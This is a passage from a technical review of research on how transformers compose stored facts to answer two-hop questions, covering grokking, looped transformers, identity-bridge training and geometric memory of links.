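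The speed of grokking followed this pattern. At a ratio of 18, the network reached 96.7% accuracy on new combinations before it had finished fitting the training data. When Wang and colleagues changed the number of entities but kept the ratio at 9, the gap between fitting and generalising stayed about the same, measured in passes through the data. With more entities, the gap is longer in training steps because each pass contains more batches. The stronger the weight decay, the faster the grokking, as expected from the argument.

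Wang and colleagues present this as a correction to earlier theories, including that of Varma and colleagues, in which grokking depends on a critical amount of data. But the two views can be reconciled. In modular arithmetic, one rule covers the entire table, so every extra training example gives a memorising network more to store without making the rule more complex. In a world of arbitrary facts, a larger dataset may also contain more facts that the step-by-step procedure has to store. The idea that training favours the more efficient procedure still holds, but the size of the dataset is a poor measure of which procedure is more efficient.

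The experiments don't establish whether the speed depends on the ratio or on coverage, the share of all in-distribution combinations that the network trains on. Because every entity has 20 facts, a ratio of 18 also means about 95% coverage, and a ratio of 9 means about 47%. Adding entities changes neither the ratio nor the coverage, but varying the number of facts per entity would separate their effects.

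The storage argument also explains the score of zero on out-of-distribution questions. No training question uses any of the 2,000 out-of-distribution facts as a second hop, so training doesn't lead the network to store them a second time. The upper layers end up with 38,000 facts instead of 40,000. On out-of-distribution questions, the network still reaches the intermediate value, which Wang and colleagues could read at layer 5 as usual, but the upper layers don't contain the fact needed for the second lookup.

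If this is right, letting the upper layers use the lower layers' copy should help. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share their weights with the first four, and the network learned to answer out-of-distribution questions, although much more slowly than in-distribution ones. Later work has refined the explanation. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) removed the failure without changing the architecture, by also showing the single facts in the second-hop position during training.

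### Two lookups side by side

On another task in the same study, the network did learn to generalise out of distribution. The 1,000 entities in this task have 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute takes one of 20 values. Given "age, John Lennon, Yoko Ono", the network has to answer "younger", "older" or "contemporary". The function has the form f(g(x₁), g(x₂)), with two intermediate values, which are the two ages in this example. Wang and colleagues trained the network on all the single facts but kept 10% of them out of the training comparisons, and used these for the out-of-distribution questions. The network again generalised only after long training.

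The circuit for comparing two entities' ages is different because its two lookups are independent. By layer 5, the network has looked up each age at that entity's position, and Lennon's age has no effect on the state that holds Ono's. Meanwhile, the network prepares the three possible answers at the attribute's position. The upper layers then compare the two ages and pick one of these answers.

In the comparison task, both lookups happen in the same layers, so one copy of each fact is enough, and the out-of-distribution facts are stored in the same place as the others. The second step applies a rule to a pair of values. There are only 400 ordered pairs, and with 7.2 training comparisons per in-distribution fact, each pair comes up about 16 times for every attribute. The upper layers have therefore already been trained on the pairs of values that out-of-distribution people produce. In the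 two-hop task, the second step is itself a lookup, and those layers may not contain the fact it needs.

In the comparison task, the intermediate values became readable only gradually during grokking. This differs from the two-hop task, probably because of the order of the tokens. The single facts give the entity before the attribute, while the comparisons start with the attribute. Learning the single facts therefore doesn't automatically put a person's age where the comparison can use it.

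In a harder version of the task, the training data left out some people's ages and included only some comparisons between them and people whose ages were given. The network then had to compare two people whose ages were missing, in cases where the answer could be deduced only by way of two other people. It got 99.3% of these comparisons right. When Wang and colleagues asked it directly for the missing ages, it gave most of them correctly. Training had led the network to form these intermediate values because they made the comparisons easier to answer.

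### From random tokens to Wikipedia

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) tried to get the same effect with real facts from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different Wikipedia articles. The dataset contains only about one such question for every two single facts, a ratio of 0.5. Abramov and colleagues took 3.6 from the earlier study as the lowest ratio at which slow grokking occurs, so they had language models write additional facts and questions to raise the ratio above that.

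Their comparison questions ask whether two places are in the same country. They expanded this set from 120 single facts and 60 questions to 1,000 facts and 8,000 questions, or 8 questions per fact. Their composition questions chain two or three facts, for example to find the nationality of someone's spouse. They expanded this set from 200 facts and 100 questions to 800 facts and 5,000 questions, or 6.25 per fact. They then trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch for up to 300,000 steps.

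The results follow the same pattern as in the artificial worlds. On comparison questions, the network reached 100% in distribution and 96% out of distribution, while a network trained without the extra data reached 59% out of distribution. Guessing gives about 50%, since the answer is yes or no. On composition questions, the network reached 93% in distribution but only 7% out of distribution, barely above the 3% without the extra data. The 95–100% accuracy the paper is known for therefore doesn't extend to chaining new facts.

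This data is natural only in a loose sense. Language models wrote most of it, and the best results come from facts cut down to short triplets such as "Paris, country, France". With full Wikipedia paragraphs, the gains outside the training distribution were modest. The paper also defines "out-of-distribution" in two ways, first as questions built from facts that no training question uses, and later as questions with entirely new combinations of entities and relations. A score of 7% would be a worse failure under the second, looser definition than under the first.

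Abramov and colleagues attribute their successes to generalising circuits, but they measured only accuracy. They didn't look for the intermediate value in the hidden states or patch anything, and they leave the logit lens for future work. A model may also be able to infer the country from some of the place names in their data, such as "Paris Louvre Museum", without having stored any fact about the place. The pattern of successes and failures therefore carries over to real-world facts, at least in simplified form, but it is still unclear whether the mechanism does.

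Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models of the GPT-2 design from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with one friend and one enemy. The biographies were in ordinary English, but inventing the facts gave the researchers more control over what the models had seen. For only one group of people, the training text also contained two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend. In the best condition, the smallest model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about this group and 1% about the other people, even though it got 82% of the single facts about those other people right.

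This result also measures only accuracy. The training text already included two-hop statements about the first group, so part of the 76% may come from memorization. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the model learned associations tied to particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most large language models make roughly one pass through a mixed collection of web text. Wang and colleagues' small network needed more than 1,100 passes over its training data before it answered nearly all new combinations. A popular fact appears on many web pages, so a language model may still be trained on it hundreds of times. But nobody sets the ratio of combinations to single facts on the web, and 2WikiMultiHopQA suggests that it is low.

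## Why can a network hold the intermediate value and still fail the second step?

Wang and colleagues' network reached the intermediate value even on the two-hop questions that it always got wrong. All of those questions joined two out-of-distribution facts, so either hop could have caused the failures. Ye and colleagues trained the same 8-layer design for up to three weeks on an artificial world of the same size. To test the hops separately, they added questions that join one in-distribution fact (I in the names of their test sets) and one out-of-distribution fact (O).

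| Test set | First hop | Second hop | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| II | In-distribution | In-distribution | Rises in the second phase of training |
| OI | Out-of-distribution | In-distribution | Rises in the third phase |
| IO | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Stays near zero |
| OO | Out-of-distribution | Out-of-distribution | Stays near zero |

Suppose no two-hop training question uses the fact that John Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. "Imagine, performer, spouse" is then an IO question. The network correctly completes both "Imagine, performer" and "John Lennon, spouse", but gets the two-hop question wrong. If the two-hop training questions instead leave out the fact that Lennon performed "Imagine", it is an OI question, and the network eventually answers it correctly.

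In the first phase of training, the network memorised the single facts and the training questions. The second phase was the grokking that Wang and colleagues had seen, and the third took much longer. The replication in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* ran for 3.5 million steps and ended with more than 80% accuracy on OI questions but near-zero accuracy on IO and OO questions. In Ye and colleagues' tests with three-hop questions, too, the network could use an out-of-distribution fact only in the first hop.

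### Facts that never serve as a second hop

Ye and colleagues removed every training question that used certain in-distribution facts in the second hop, but kept the questions that used them in the first. The network then failed on new questions that used these facts in the second hop. Its accuracy on other questions didn't change, even on those that used the same facts in the first hop. A fact therefore has to appear in the second hop of some training questions before the network can use it there, but those questions don't have to contain the same combination of facts as the test question. The more often a fact appeared in the second hop, the earlier in training the network could answer new questions that used it there.

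The single facts mattered less. In another run, Ye and colleagues removed all of them and trained only on two-hop questions. The network still learned to answer new II questions, though later than with the single facts. No training example in that run states who performed "Imagine". But "Imagine, performer" and "Jealous Guy, performer" lead to the same answer whichever relation comes next, so a network that gives both the same internal state has less to store. Presumably this is how it formed an internal state that works as "John Lennon" without ever having to output the name there.

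### Decodable but not yet used

In the study's central measurement, Ye and colleagues used the logit lens to read the layer 5 hidden state at the first relation, both directly and after the remaining layers had processed it in an unrelated question. The table gives the share of cases in which each method recovered the intermediate value.

| Method | First-hop fact | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
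| Logit lens | In-distribution | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| Logit lens | Out-of-distribution | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |
| Remaining layers, then output | In-distribution | 97.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Remaining layers, then output | Out-of-distribution | 83.7% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

During memorisation, the logit lens found the right entity in 92.1% of in-distribution cases, but cross-query patching almost never worked at any layer or position. For example, inserting the state for Lennon into a question about the mother of another song's performer didn't make the network answer with Lennon's mother. Over the rest of training, the logit lens's success rate rose by less than 8 percentage points, while the network went from answering hardly any new II questions to answering them reliably.

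Much of the 92.1% comes from learning the single facts, because training on "Imagine, performer" pushes the state at "performer" towards Lennon's name. This effect may be missing very early in training. At step 3,000 of the replication, the final answer was already becoming readable, but the intermediate value was not yet clear.

Ye and colleagues also report that in the second phase, intermediate values from out-of-distribution facts were as decodable as the others, although the network couldn't yet answer OI questions. Their logit lens results don't support this, since the figures were 81.3% for out-of-distribution facts and 98.8% for the others. The gap is much smaller, 98.6% against 99.9%, when the state is run through the network's remaining layers before decoding. Those layers could nearly always turn the state into the right name, but they couldn't yet use it to find that person's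 spouse.

Conversely, a network also seems able to use an intermediate value that it can't output as an answer. In one run, Ye and colleagues removed the in-distribution single facts from training but kept the out-of-distribution ones and all the two-hop questions. If the network represented intermediate values in a form it could output, it should have been able to supply the missing facts. It supplied some at first, but became less able to do so while its accuracy on II questions kept rising. The network had apparently switched to a form it couldn't output. This evidence is indirect, because Ye and colleagues tested the network on the missing facts and didn't patch its hidden states in this run.

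But when only some of the in-distribution single facts were removed, the network recovered the missing ones at about the time it began to answer new II questions. If "Imagine, performer" is missing but "Jealous Guy, performer" remains, the two-hop questions give both pairs the same internal state, and the remaining fact ties that state to Lennon's name.

### One representation per entity

Accuracy on new questions depended on how similar the network's states for the same entity were across questions, rather than on whether the entity could be decoded from them. For example, "Imagine, performer" and "Sean Lennon, father" both lead to John Lennon. In the memorising network, his name can be decoded from the states for both questions, but the states otherwise point in different directions, so an answer that the upper layers have attached to one may not carry over to the other.

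Ye and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For each entity they averaged the layer 5 states that come from in-distribution facts, which gives a centre c. They then computed two scores:

cohesion = average of cos(h, c) over states h from in-distribution facts

alignment = average of cos(h, c) over states h from out-of-distribution facts

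Cohesion rose together with accuracy on II questions, and alignment rose later, together with accuracy on OI questions. Neither score compares the network's states for Lennon with its states for other people, so both would also rise if all the network's states shifted in the same direction.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* avoids this weakness with a patching experiment that replaces an entity's state with another state for the same entity. Replacements from in-distribution facts began to work as accuracy on II questions improved, and replacements from out-of-distribution facts began to work only later, as accuracy on OI questions improved.

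A network that has formed similar states for the same entity must still learn to use them in the second step. When Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on the same data, cohesion levelled off early while accuracy on II questions was still climbing. The same happened with three-hop questions. On OI questions, the network has already learned to use these states by the third phase, and accuracy and alignment stayed close together even in the larger model, where both fluctuated a lot.

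The out-of-distribution states seem to align only when a large majority of the facts are in-distribution. The network reached the third phase with 80% in-distribution facts, but with 50% or 30%, alignment stayed low and the network never learned to answer OI questions. It also failed on them when Ye and colleagues removed all the in-distribution single facts. Without those facts, nothing connects the representation of Lennon that the network learns from two-hop questions to Lennon as named in the remaining single facts.

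Ye and colleagues call the success on OI questions illusory, because it depends on this alignment and the network never learned to use new facts in general. That seems too harsh. A network that maps a fact it has seen only in isolation to a shared representation of Lennon, and then finds his spouse from there, is doing what step-by-step computation requires. But it can't do the same with a new fact in the second hop.

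### What single facts teach the upper layers

According to the storage argument, the upper layers lack a copy of the out-of-distribution facts. But the network trains on those facts many times, and every layer takes part. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes a reason the upper layers still don't learn them. When the input is "John Lennon, spouse", the lower layers find Yoko Ono by layer 5, so the upper layers only have to turn her representation into a high score for her name. When the input is "Imagine, performer, spouse", the upper layers receive Lennon and "spouse" instead, and have to do the lookup themselves.

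The researchers tested this by fitting a matrix W that predicts the last layer's state from an earlier one at the same position:

h_last ≈ W h_earlier

For single facts, the linear fit predicted the output almost perfectly from layer 5 onwards, even on held-out facts. So on single facts the upper layers act almost as a linear map to the output. This alone doesn't rule out that those layers could do a lookup, since layers can behave simply on one kind of input and not on another. For two-hop questions, the fit at the second relation was clearly worse at layer 5 and improved only gradually in later layers.

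Blocking attention gives more direct evidence. For single facts, the researchers stopped the relation's position from attending to the entity's position in three neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking lower layers greatly reduced accuracy, but blocking layers 6 to 8 had little effect. For two-hop questions, they stopped the second relation from attending to the first. Blocking the lower layers then had little effect, while blocking layers 6 to 8 brought accuracy close to zero. The second hop therefore depends on upper-layer attention that is barely used in recalling single facts.

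### Training the upper layers directly

If the upper layers fail only because they need more training, then training them on single facts in a suitable format should fix the problem. To test this, the researchers collected the layer 5 states for every entity and relation from two-hop training questions. They then fed pairs of these states into layer 6, such as the state for Lennon with the state for "spouse", and trained layers 6 to 8 to output Yoko Ono. They did this for all the out-of-distribution facts, in rounds that alternated with ordinary training, and never showed the network a two-hop question that used any of those facts.

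Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially after 7,750 steps of extra training, compared with 3.5 million steps of standard training before it. This is good evidence that the failure lies in the second hop and that the states arriving from the first hop were usable. The improvement is not very surprising, because the upper layers receive almost the same pair of states in a real two-hop question. The extra steps gave those layers the training that Ye and colleagues had found to be missing.

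Two variants used the ordinary embeddings of the entity and relation instead of hidden states. When the researchers fed these embeddings into the fifth layer after each pass through the data, accuracy on IO questions reached nearly 100%, but accuracy on OI questions fell to about 6%. The additional training apparently disturbed the alignment between states for the same entity. The researchers then removed the single facts from ordinary training and taught them to the lower and upper halves separately, which recovered part of the lost accuracy.

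| Network | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Over 80% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Upper half also trained on embeddings | About 6% | Nearly 100% | About 4% |
| Both halves trained separately on embeddings | 25% | High | 15% |
| Looped, artificial facts | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Looped, facts from Wikidata | 98% | 79% | 66% |

Accuracy on OO questions stayed low in both variants because both hops use facts that the network has seen only in isolation. The first hop has to turn one of these facts into a state the upper layers can use, and the upper layers then have to look up the other.

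### Running the same layers twice

A looped transformer avoids the need for a second copy. It applies one stack of layers, written F here, again and again:

h⁽ʳ⁺¹⁾ = F(h⁽ʳ⁾)

In a looped model, the layers that find Lennon's spouse on the first pass are also available on the second. Wang and colleagues had already found that sharing weights helped, though slowly. The looped rows of the table come from a GPT-2-style model in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. An appendix gives lower figures for the artificial facts, about 80% on OI and 60% on OO questions, but both are still far above the standard network's OO score. The Wikidata test uses a densely connected set of facts centred on people and limits how often any one answer can follow a pair of relations, which makes guessing harder.

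Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained a 4-layer stack on an artificial world of the same size and tested it on OO questions. With one pass through the stack, the network failed completely. With two passes, it learned to answer the questions in about 7,000 epochs (full runs through the training data), and with four passes, it took about 2,000. It learned to do this only after it had reached near-perfect accuracy on II questions. An ordinary 8-layer transformer, which does as much computation as two passes through the 4-layer stack, failed in the same way as Wang and colleagues' network.

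Patching suggests that looped networks reuse one representation. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026) examined a looped model released by Kohli and colleagues, using chains of ten hops. At one token position, they replaced only the part of the state along directions that a probe had linked to entities. Replacing this part in loops 2 to 5 with one from a different entity changed the final answer to the one that entity implied in 79–97% of cases. Changes of the same size in random directions did this far less often. When the replacement came from the same entity, reached through other relations, the original answer survived in more than 99.5% of cases.

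Looping can also help when storage isn't the problem. *Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) examines two pretrained looped language models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, on questions whose facts are in the prompt. After one loop, both models answered nearly every one-hop question, but Ouro-1.4B failed on 42% of the two-hop questions and Ouro-2.6B on 35%. Later loops corrected some of these failures, but on natural questions they helped the larger model less and the smaller one not at all.

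### A readable value in the wrong format

Looping makes the facts available to both hops, but a looped network can still fail. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with two separate groups of 500 entities that share the same relations. The network learned all the single facts about both groups but saw two-hop questions about only one. It trained on 2 two-hop questions per in-distribution fact, compared with 7.2 in Kohli and colleagues' work. A plain looped transformer correctly answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the group it had seen in two-hop training, but only 8.3% of those about the other group.

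Missing knowledge can't explain the 8.3%, because the network could already recall every fact after one loop. On two-hop questions about the second group, the output layer gave the correct intermediate value a probability of almost 1. Each hop worked on its own, and the layers for the second lookup were the same ones that had just done the first.

However, the first loop starts from word embeddings, while the second starts from the hidden states the first produced. The cosine similarity between the hidden state for the intermediate value and that entity's embedding was 0.33 for the first group and 0.27 for the second. A cosine of 0.27 means that only about 7% of the vector's squared length lies along the embedding. The output layer can still identify the right name because the rest of the vector doesn't favour any other name strongly enough to outscore it. But the next loop's layers take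 the entire vector as input. In the more successful looped network of *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the corresponding similarity was 0.68.

Fu and colleagues then repaired the state without retraining anything. Between the loops, at the first relation, they mixed in the embedding e of the entity that the output layer ranked highest:

h ← (1 − α)h + α · norm(e)

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second group rose from 8.3% to 25.9%, and with α around 0.5, it approached 100% for both groups. No weights had changed, so the network must already have been able to perform the second hop when given an input in the right format.

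DiscoLoop builds this repair into training. After each loop except the last, it keeps the hidden state at every position and adds a blend of word embeddings, each weighted by the probability p that the output layer gives to that word:

h ← h + α · norm(p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …)

In Fu and colleagues' experiments, this network passed 80% accuracy on both groups soon after epoch 500 and became nearly perfect on both. On a version of the task in simple English, it reached about 95% on the second group. On three-hop questions, it reached roughly 65% on that group, while the plain looped network stayed near zero. They also trained language models with 440 million parameters, and DiscoLoop averaged 50.5 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 49.3 for a plain loop. That gain is small and comes from one model of each kind, and the benchmarks don't isolate two-hop recall.

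### When the second loop copies the first

An independent test (Zhang and Chen, 2026, *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*) supports the diagnosis but not the published design. They trained DiscoLoop 32 times, and it never learned to answer questions about the second group. The feedback also acts at the position where the network gives its answer. If the first loop has memorised the answer to a training question, the second loop can copy it, and the question no longer trains the second hop.

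Zhang and Chen confirmed the copying by replacing the feedback at single positions. When they put another entity into the feedback at the answer position, the network answered every new question with that entity. When they changed the intermediate value at the first relation, at most 1% of answers changed to the one the new value implied. Two networks they trained without feedback at the answer position reached 97% and 100% on the second group. Changing the intermediate value in these networks produced the implied answer in 94% and 99% of cases. The reason the original runs didn't show this copying is unclear, partly because the DiscoLoop paper doesn't give the model size or training settings for this task.

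Zhang and Chen also built their own looped networks, called Baton, which pass the intermediate value to the second loop in a separate slot as a word embedding. When they trained one version to predict only the answer, it answered 99% of second-group questions correctly. They then put the hidden state itself into the slot, scaled to the length of a typical embedding, and retrained. The state still identified the correct intermediate value in at least 99.9% of second-group questions, but accuracy on those questions never exceeded about 3%. Accuracy on the first group still reached 92–94%, so the second loop had learned to use hidden states only for entities that had served as intermediate values in training.

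The second hop doesn't always need a word embedding, since the looped networks of Kohli and colleagues completed it while passing on only hidden states. They had more two-hop questions to learn from than Zhang and Chen's plain looped network, which failed with both 2 and 4 such questions per in-distribution fact. Training on more of these questions may bring the hidden states into a format that the first layers can use.

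A network that has learned the second hop can later lose it. When Zhang and Chen trained the same version of Baton to predict every token, as language models do, its accuracy on the second group peaked at 78% on average and ended at 49%. The network still recalled every fact about that group, and in nearly all runs it found the right intermediate value for at least 86% of the questions. Supplying the correct value by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 points. The decline happens in the second hop, and Zhang and Chen don't yet know what causes it.

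## Can a network answer new combinations without computing the intermediate value?

The networks in the last section often held the right intermediate value but still gave the wrong answer. A network can also answer two-hop questions it has never seen without any part of it looking up a second fact. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) studied a model of this kind that is simple enough to check by hand.

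### Adding up token scores

In the simplest version of Lin and colleagues' artificial world, each subject leads to one intermediate entity and each intermediate entity leads to one answer. The model trains on every first hop, such as "Imagine, performer" with the output John Lennon, and on every second hop, such as "John Lennon, spouse" with the output Yoko Ono. It never trains on two-hop questions about any entity. Lin and colleagues add one trivial kind of example, called the identity bridge, in which the input is an intermediate entity and the correct output is the same entity, so "John Lennon" maps to John Lennon.

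The model adds up the embeddings of all the tokens in the question and multiplies the total by an output matrix P:

scores = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + …) P

This amounts to a single transformer layer that attends equally to every token and has no non-linear part. Each token therefore contributes a fixed row of scores, regardless of the other tokens or their order.

Suppose there are three songs, "Imagine", "Superstition" and "Heroes", with three performers and three spouses. The scores below use constants from one step of Lin and colleagues' proof. A trained model would have different numbers, but these meet all the training requirements. The first four rows give each token's contribution, and the last three add them up.

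| Input | John Lennon | Each other performer | Yoko Ono | Each other spouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Imagine" | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| "John Lennon" | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| "performer" | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| "spouse" | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Imagine, performer | 1.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| John Lennon, spouse | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Imagine, performer, spouse | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

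Yoko Ono scores highest on the two-hop question, at 0.75, while Lennon and the other spouses each score 0.25. Ono's score doesn't include anything from the row for "John Lennon". "Spouse" raises the scores of all three spouses equally, so only the 0.25 in the row for "Imagine" sets Ono apart, and no training example paired the song with her.

The model can also answer without the first hop. When "performer" is removed, leaving the question "Imagine, spouse", Ono scores 1.25 and the other spouses score 0.75. The model still answers Ono, and the margin over the other spouses is unchanged.

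### Where the link to Yoko Ono comes from

In the table, the row for "Imagine" is exactly half the row for "John Lennon". Training on "Imagine, performer" only requires the song's row to favour Lennon. Training also copies the rest of Lennon's row, including his link to Ono, into the song's row because doing so makes the weights smaller.

Lin and colleagues start from earlier theory about what happens when gradient descent continues after a network has fitted its data. In models like this one, the weights drift towards a solution that is as small as possible while keeping every correct score at least 1 ahead of every wrong one. For a table of scores W = EP, the smallest possible size of the two factors is

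½(‖E‖² + ‖P‖²) = σ₁ + σ₂ + …

where the σs are the singular values of W, which measure the strength of its independent patterns. A table whose rows are multiples of one another has fewer such patterns, so training favours tables of low rank.

The effect shows up in just four numbers, which measure how much each token favours its own partner over the others of the same kind. "John Lennon" favours Lennon by 2 and Ono by 1. "Imagine" favours Lennon by 1, and training leaves its preference for Ono, c, free. For this block of four numbers, the sum of the singular values is

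√(2² + 1² + 1² + c² + 2|1 − 2c|)

With c = 0, this is about 2.83. With c = 0.5, the two rows become proportional and it falls to 2.5, so linking the song to Ono gives a lower value than leaving the link out. This difference is the source of the bias, although the full problem has other terms and the proof needs an additional assumption and a large enough number of entities.

The identity bridge also changes how the relations affect the scores. When "John Lennon" appears alone, Lennon's score must exceed Ono's by at least 1, and when "spouse" follows, Ono's must exceed Lennon's by at least 1. So "spouse" must shift the difference by at least 2, which is enough to overcome "performer" when both words appear. Without the identity examples, the two relations have opposite effects that cancel out in a two-hop question. The song then gives the right spouse no advantage, and Lennon scores higher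 than Ono. Lin and colleagues proved that under their assumption the model fails on every two-hop question in this case.

Adding the identity examples also let an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer answer two-hop questions it hadn't been trained on. When Lin and colleagues kept correct identity examples for only some of the intermediate entities, accuracy closely followed the share they kept. That suggests the examples work entity by entity and don't teach the network a general rule for connecting hops.

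They also ran a patching test on a transformer trained without the identity examples. They replaced "John Lennon" in "John Lennon, spouse" with the hidden state at "performer" after "Imagine". The network never produced the right spouse, so the state that led it to output "John Lennon" didn't work as John Lennon when used as an input. Language models may already get something like the identity examples from pretraining, since text often repeats names. Lin and colleagues found that checkpoints of OLMo 2 were consistently good at repeating an entity on request.

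### More than one answer per subject

A model that only adds up token scores can't always pick the right answer when a subject has several possible answers. Suppose Lennon performed one song that Paul McCartney wrote, and McCartney performed another that Lennon wrote. For the first song, the performer's spouse is Yoko Ono and the writer's spouse is Linda McCartney. For the second, it is the other way round. The model can't get all four questions right, because the scores of the four correct answers add up to the same total as the scores of the four answers with the two women swapped. Both totals contain the same token contributions, so at least one wrong answer must score at least as high as the right one.

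Lin and colleagues varied the number of first relations per subject, C, from 1 to 9. Each relation led to a different intermediate entity and from there to a different answer. When C was 1, transformers in the style of LLaMA, Qwen3 and Gemma were all nearly perfect on two-hop questions. Their accuracy fell steadily as C increased.

The accuracy of a standard GPT-2-style transformer fell together with that of the summing model, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the transformer uses the same shortcut. The parallel decline is suggestive because a transformer can combine "Imagine" with "performer" in ways other than summing. It would be weak evidence on its own, since different procedures can easily lose accuracy at the same rate, but the two models also assign scores in a similar pattern at C = 1. Small initial weights or strong weight decay recovered much of the lost accuracy.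 In those networks, the hidden state after "Imagine, performer" moved closer to the state for "John Lennon", so they may be doing something nearer to step-by-step computation.

The summing model also struggles with three-hop questions, which require a link from the first entity to the last. Training on single facts and identity examples wasn't enough to produce that link. The model succeeded only when its training also included two-hop questions covering the first two hops and the last two.

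Lin and colleagues looked for the same direct link in pretrained language models. They fine-tuned the models on single facts, then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as one about the city where a novel was born rather than the city where its author was born. Fine-tuning made the answer to the shortened prompt much more probable when the models then got the full two-hop question right, but only slightly more probable when they still got it wrong. This difference is consistent with a direct link between subject and answer. But because a novel can't be born, the models may have inferred that the prompt meant its author, so the test can't rule out that they used the author as an intermediate value.

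### Links stored as a map

The shortcut in the summing model comes from the way its embeddings line up. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, argue that embeddings often do this when networks memorise facts, and that the effect can span many links. They distinguish two ways of storing a set of links. Let Φ(u) be the embedding of u, and let s(u, v) be the score the network gives v when the input is u. In associative storage,

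s(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

W = Φ(u₁)Φ(v₁)ᵀ + Φ(u₂)Φ(v₂)ᵀ + …

with one term in W for each stored link. The embeddings are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular, so they say nothing about which entities belong together. If they have length 1, the score is about 1 when a link between u and v is in W and about 0 otherwise. To find an entity two links away, the network has to apply W twice.

In geometric storage, the embeddings themselves hold the links:

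s(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

Linked entities have similar embeddings, and entities a few links apart have fairly similar ones, even if they never appeared together in training. Comparing two entities' embeddings therefore gives a rough measure of how many links separate them.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained a minimal model, with no layers between the embeddings and the output, on a ring of 15 entities, each linked only to its two neighbours. The model used only two dimensions and placed the entities around a circle. On an evenly spaced circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.91, entities two links apart 0.67, and those seven links apart −0.98. The embeddings can therefore reflect distances of several links, even though the model was trained only on single links.

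The long-range information comes from the strongest patterns in the data, which are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. Let A be a matrix with a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere, so that Aᵏ counts the routes of k links between each pair. An eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ is also an eigenvector of Aᵏ, with eigenvalue λᵏ. If two eigenvectors have eigenvalues 2 and 1 in A, their eigenvalues in A⁵ are 32 and 1. Embeddings that keep mainly the strongest patterns of A therefore keep what matters most for long routes.

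This may also explain the identity bridge, because an example that maps b to b links an entity to itself. Without such self-links, A usually has large negative eigenvalues, whose patterns push neighbours apart and pull together entities that are two links away from each other. Adding a self-link to every entity raises each eigenvalue by 1, so the most negative one on the ring goes from about −1.96 to −0.96. When Noroozizadeh and colleagues added self-links to a ring, the zigzags in the embeddings largely disappeared. They suggest this is why identity statements help with two-hop questions, though they didn't test it on such questions.

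### Finding the right path in one comparison

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested whether a network can answer questions with this kind of map by using a path-star graph, in which many separate paths of equal length run outwards from one central node. The network is given the last node of a path and has to name the path's first node after the centre. Working step by step, it would have to go back along the path one node at a time until it reached the centre.

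The network was trained on every link in both directions, and on questions about 75% of the paths. The training signal for these questions came only from the first node. The remaining paths shared only the centre node with the training paths, so the network had been trained only on their individual links.

Accuracy on held-out paths was as high as 100%. The largest graphs had 10,000 paths, so a random guess would be right 0.01% of the time. Even when transformers weren't perfect, they scored far above chance on paths of up to length 10. Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention, also succeeded.

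This is surprising if the network stores links associatively. It would then need a ten-step lookup, and a procedure with nine correct steps and one wrong one does no better than chance, so the correct procedure should be hard to learn from final answers alone. The problem is much easier if the network stores a map in which all the nodes on a path have similar embeddings. It then only has to pick the neighbour of the centre whose embedding best matches the last node's.

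For held-out paths, the embeddings of the last node and the first node after the centre were more similar to each other than to those of nodes on other paths. The same pattern appeared when the transformer was trained only on links. Fine-tuning such a network on questions about paths then led to high accuracy on held-out paths, but the accuracy usually collapsed soon afterwards.

In another run, Noroozizadeh and colleagues fixed the embeddings at their random starting values, so the network could not build a map in them. It failed to learn the path task even after 50,000 passes through the data. They call this preliminary evidence. Later layers could in principle have built their own map, and fixing the embeddings may have made training harder in other ways. They also did not patch any hidden states, so the successful networks might still take some steps along the path, even though the map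 makes this unnecessary.

It is unclear why the map forms at all, as the paper's title states. The networks had room to store every link associatively. On small graphs with fixed embeddings, a wide network did so within two training steps, whereas learning a map took about 100 or more. For a path-star graph, which has about as many links as nodes, the map is also no more compact than associative storage. The researchers trace the map to the preference for strong eigenvectors, but they can't yet explain why that preference prevails in deeper networks.

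The path task also suits a map unusually well because only one kind of closeness matters, whereas two-hop questions about facts involve many kinds. Yoko Ono and Julia Lennon are both two links from "Imagine", so distance alone can't distinguish the performer's spouse from his mother. The second relation can help by restricting the candidates to spouses or to mothers, as it does in the summing model, but it can't help when a song's performer and its writer both have spouses. In the world Wang and colleagues used, each entity has 20 facts and so up to 400 two-hop answers, which makes a solution based on closeness alone much less plausible.

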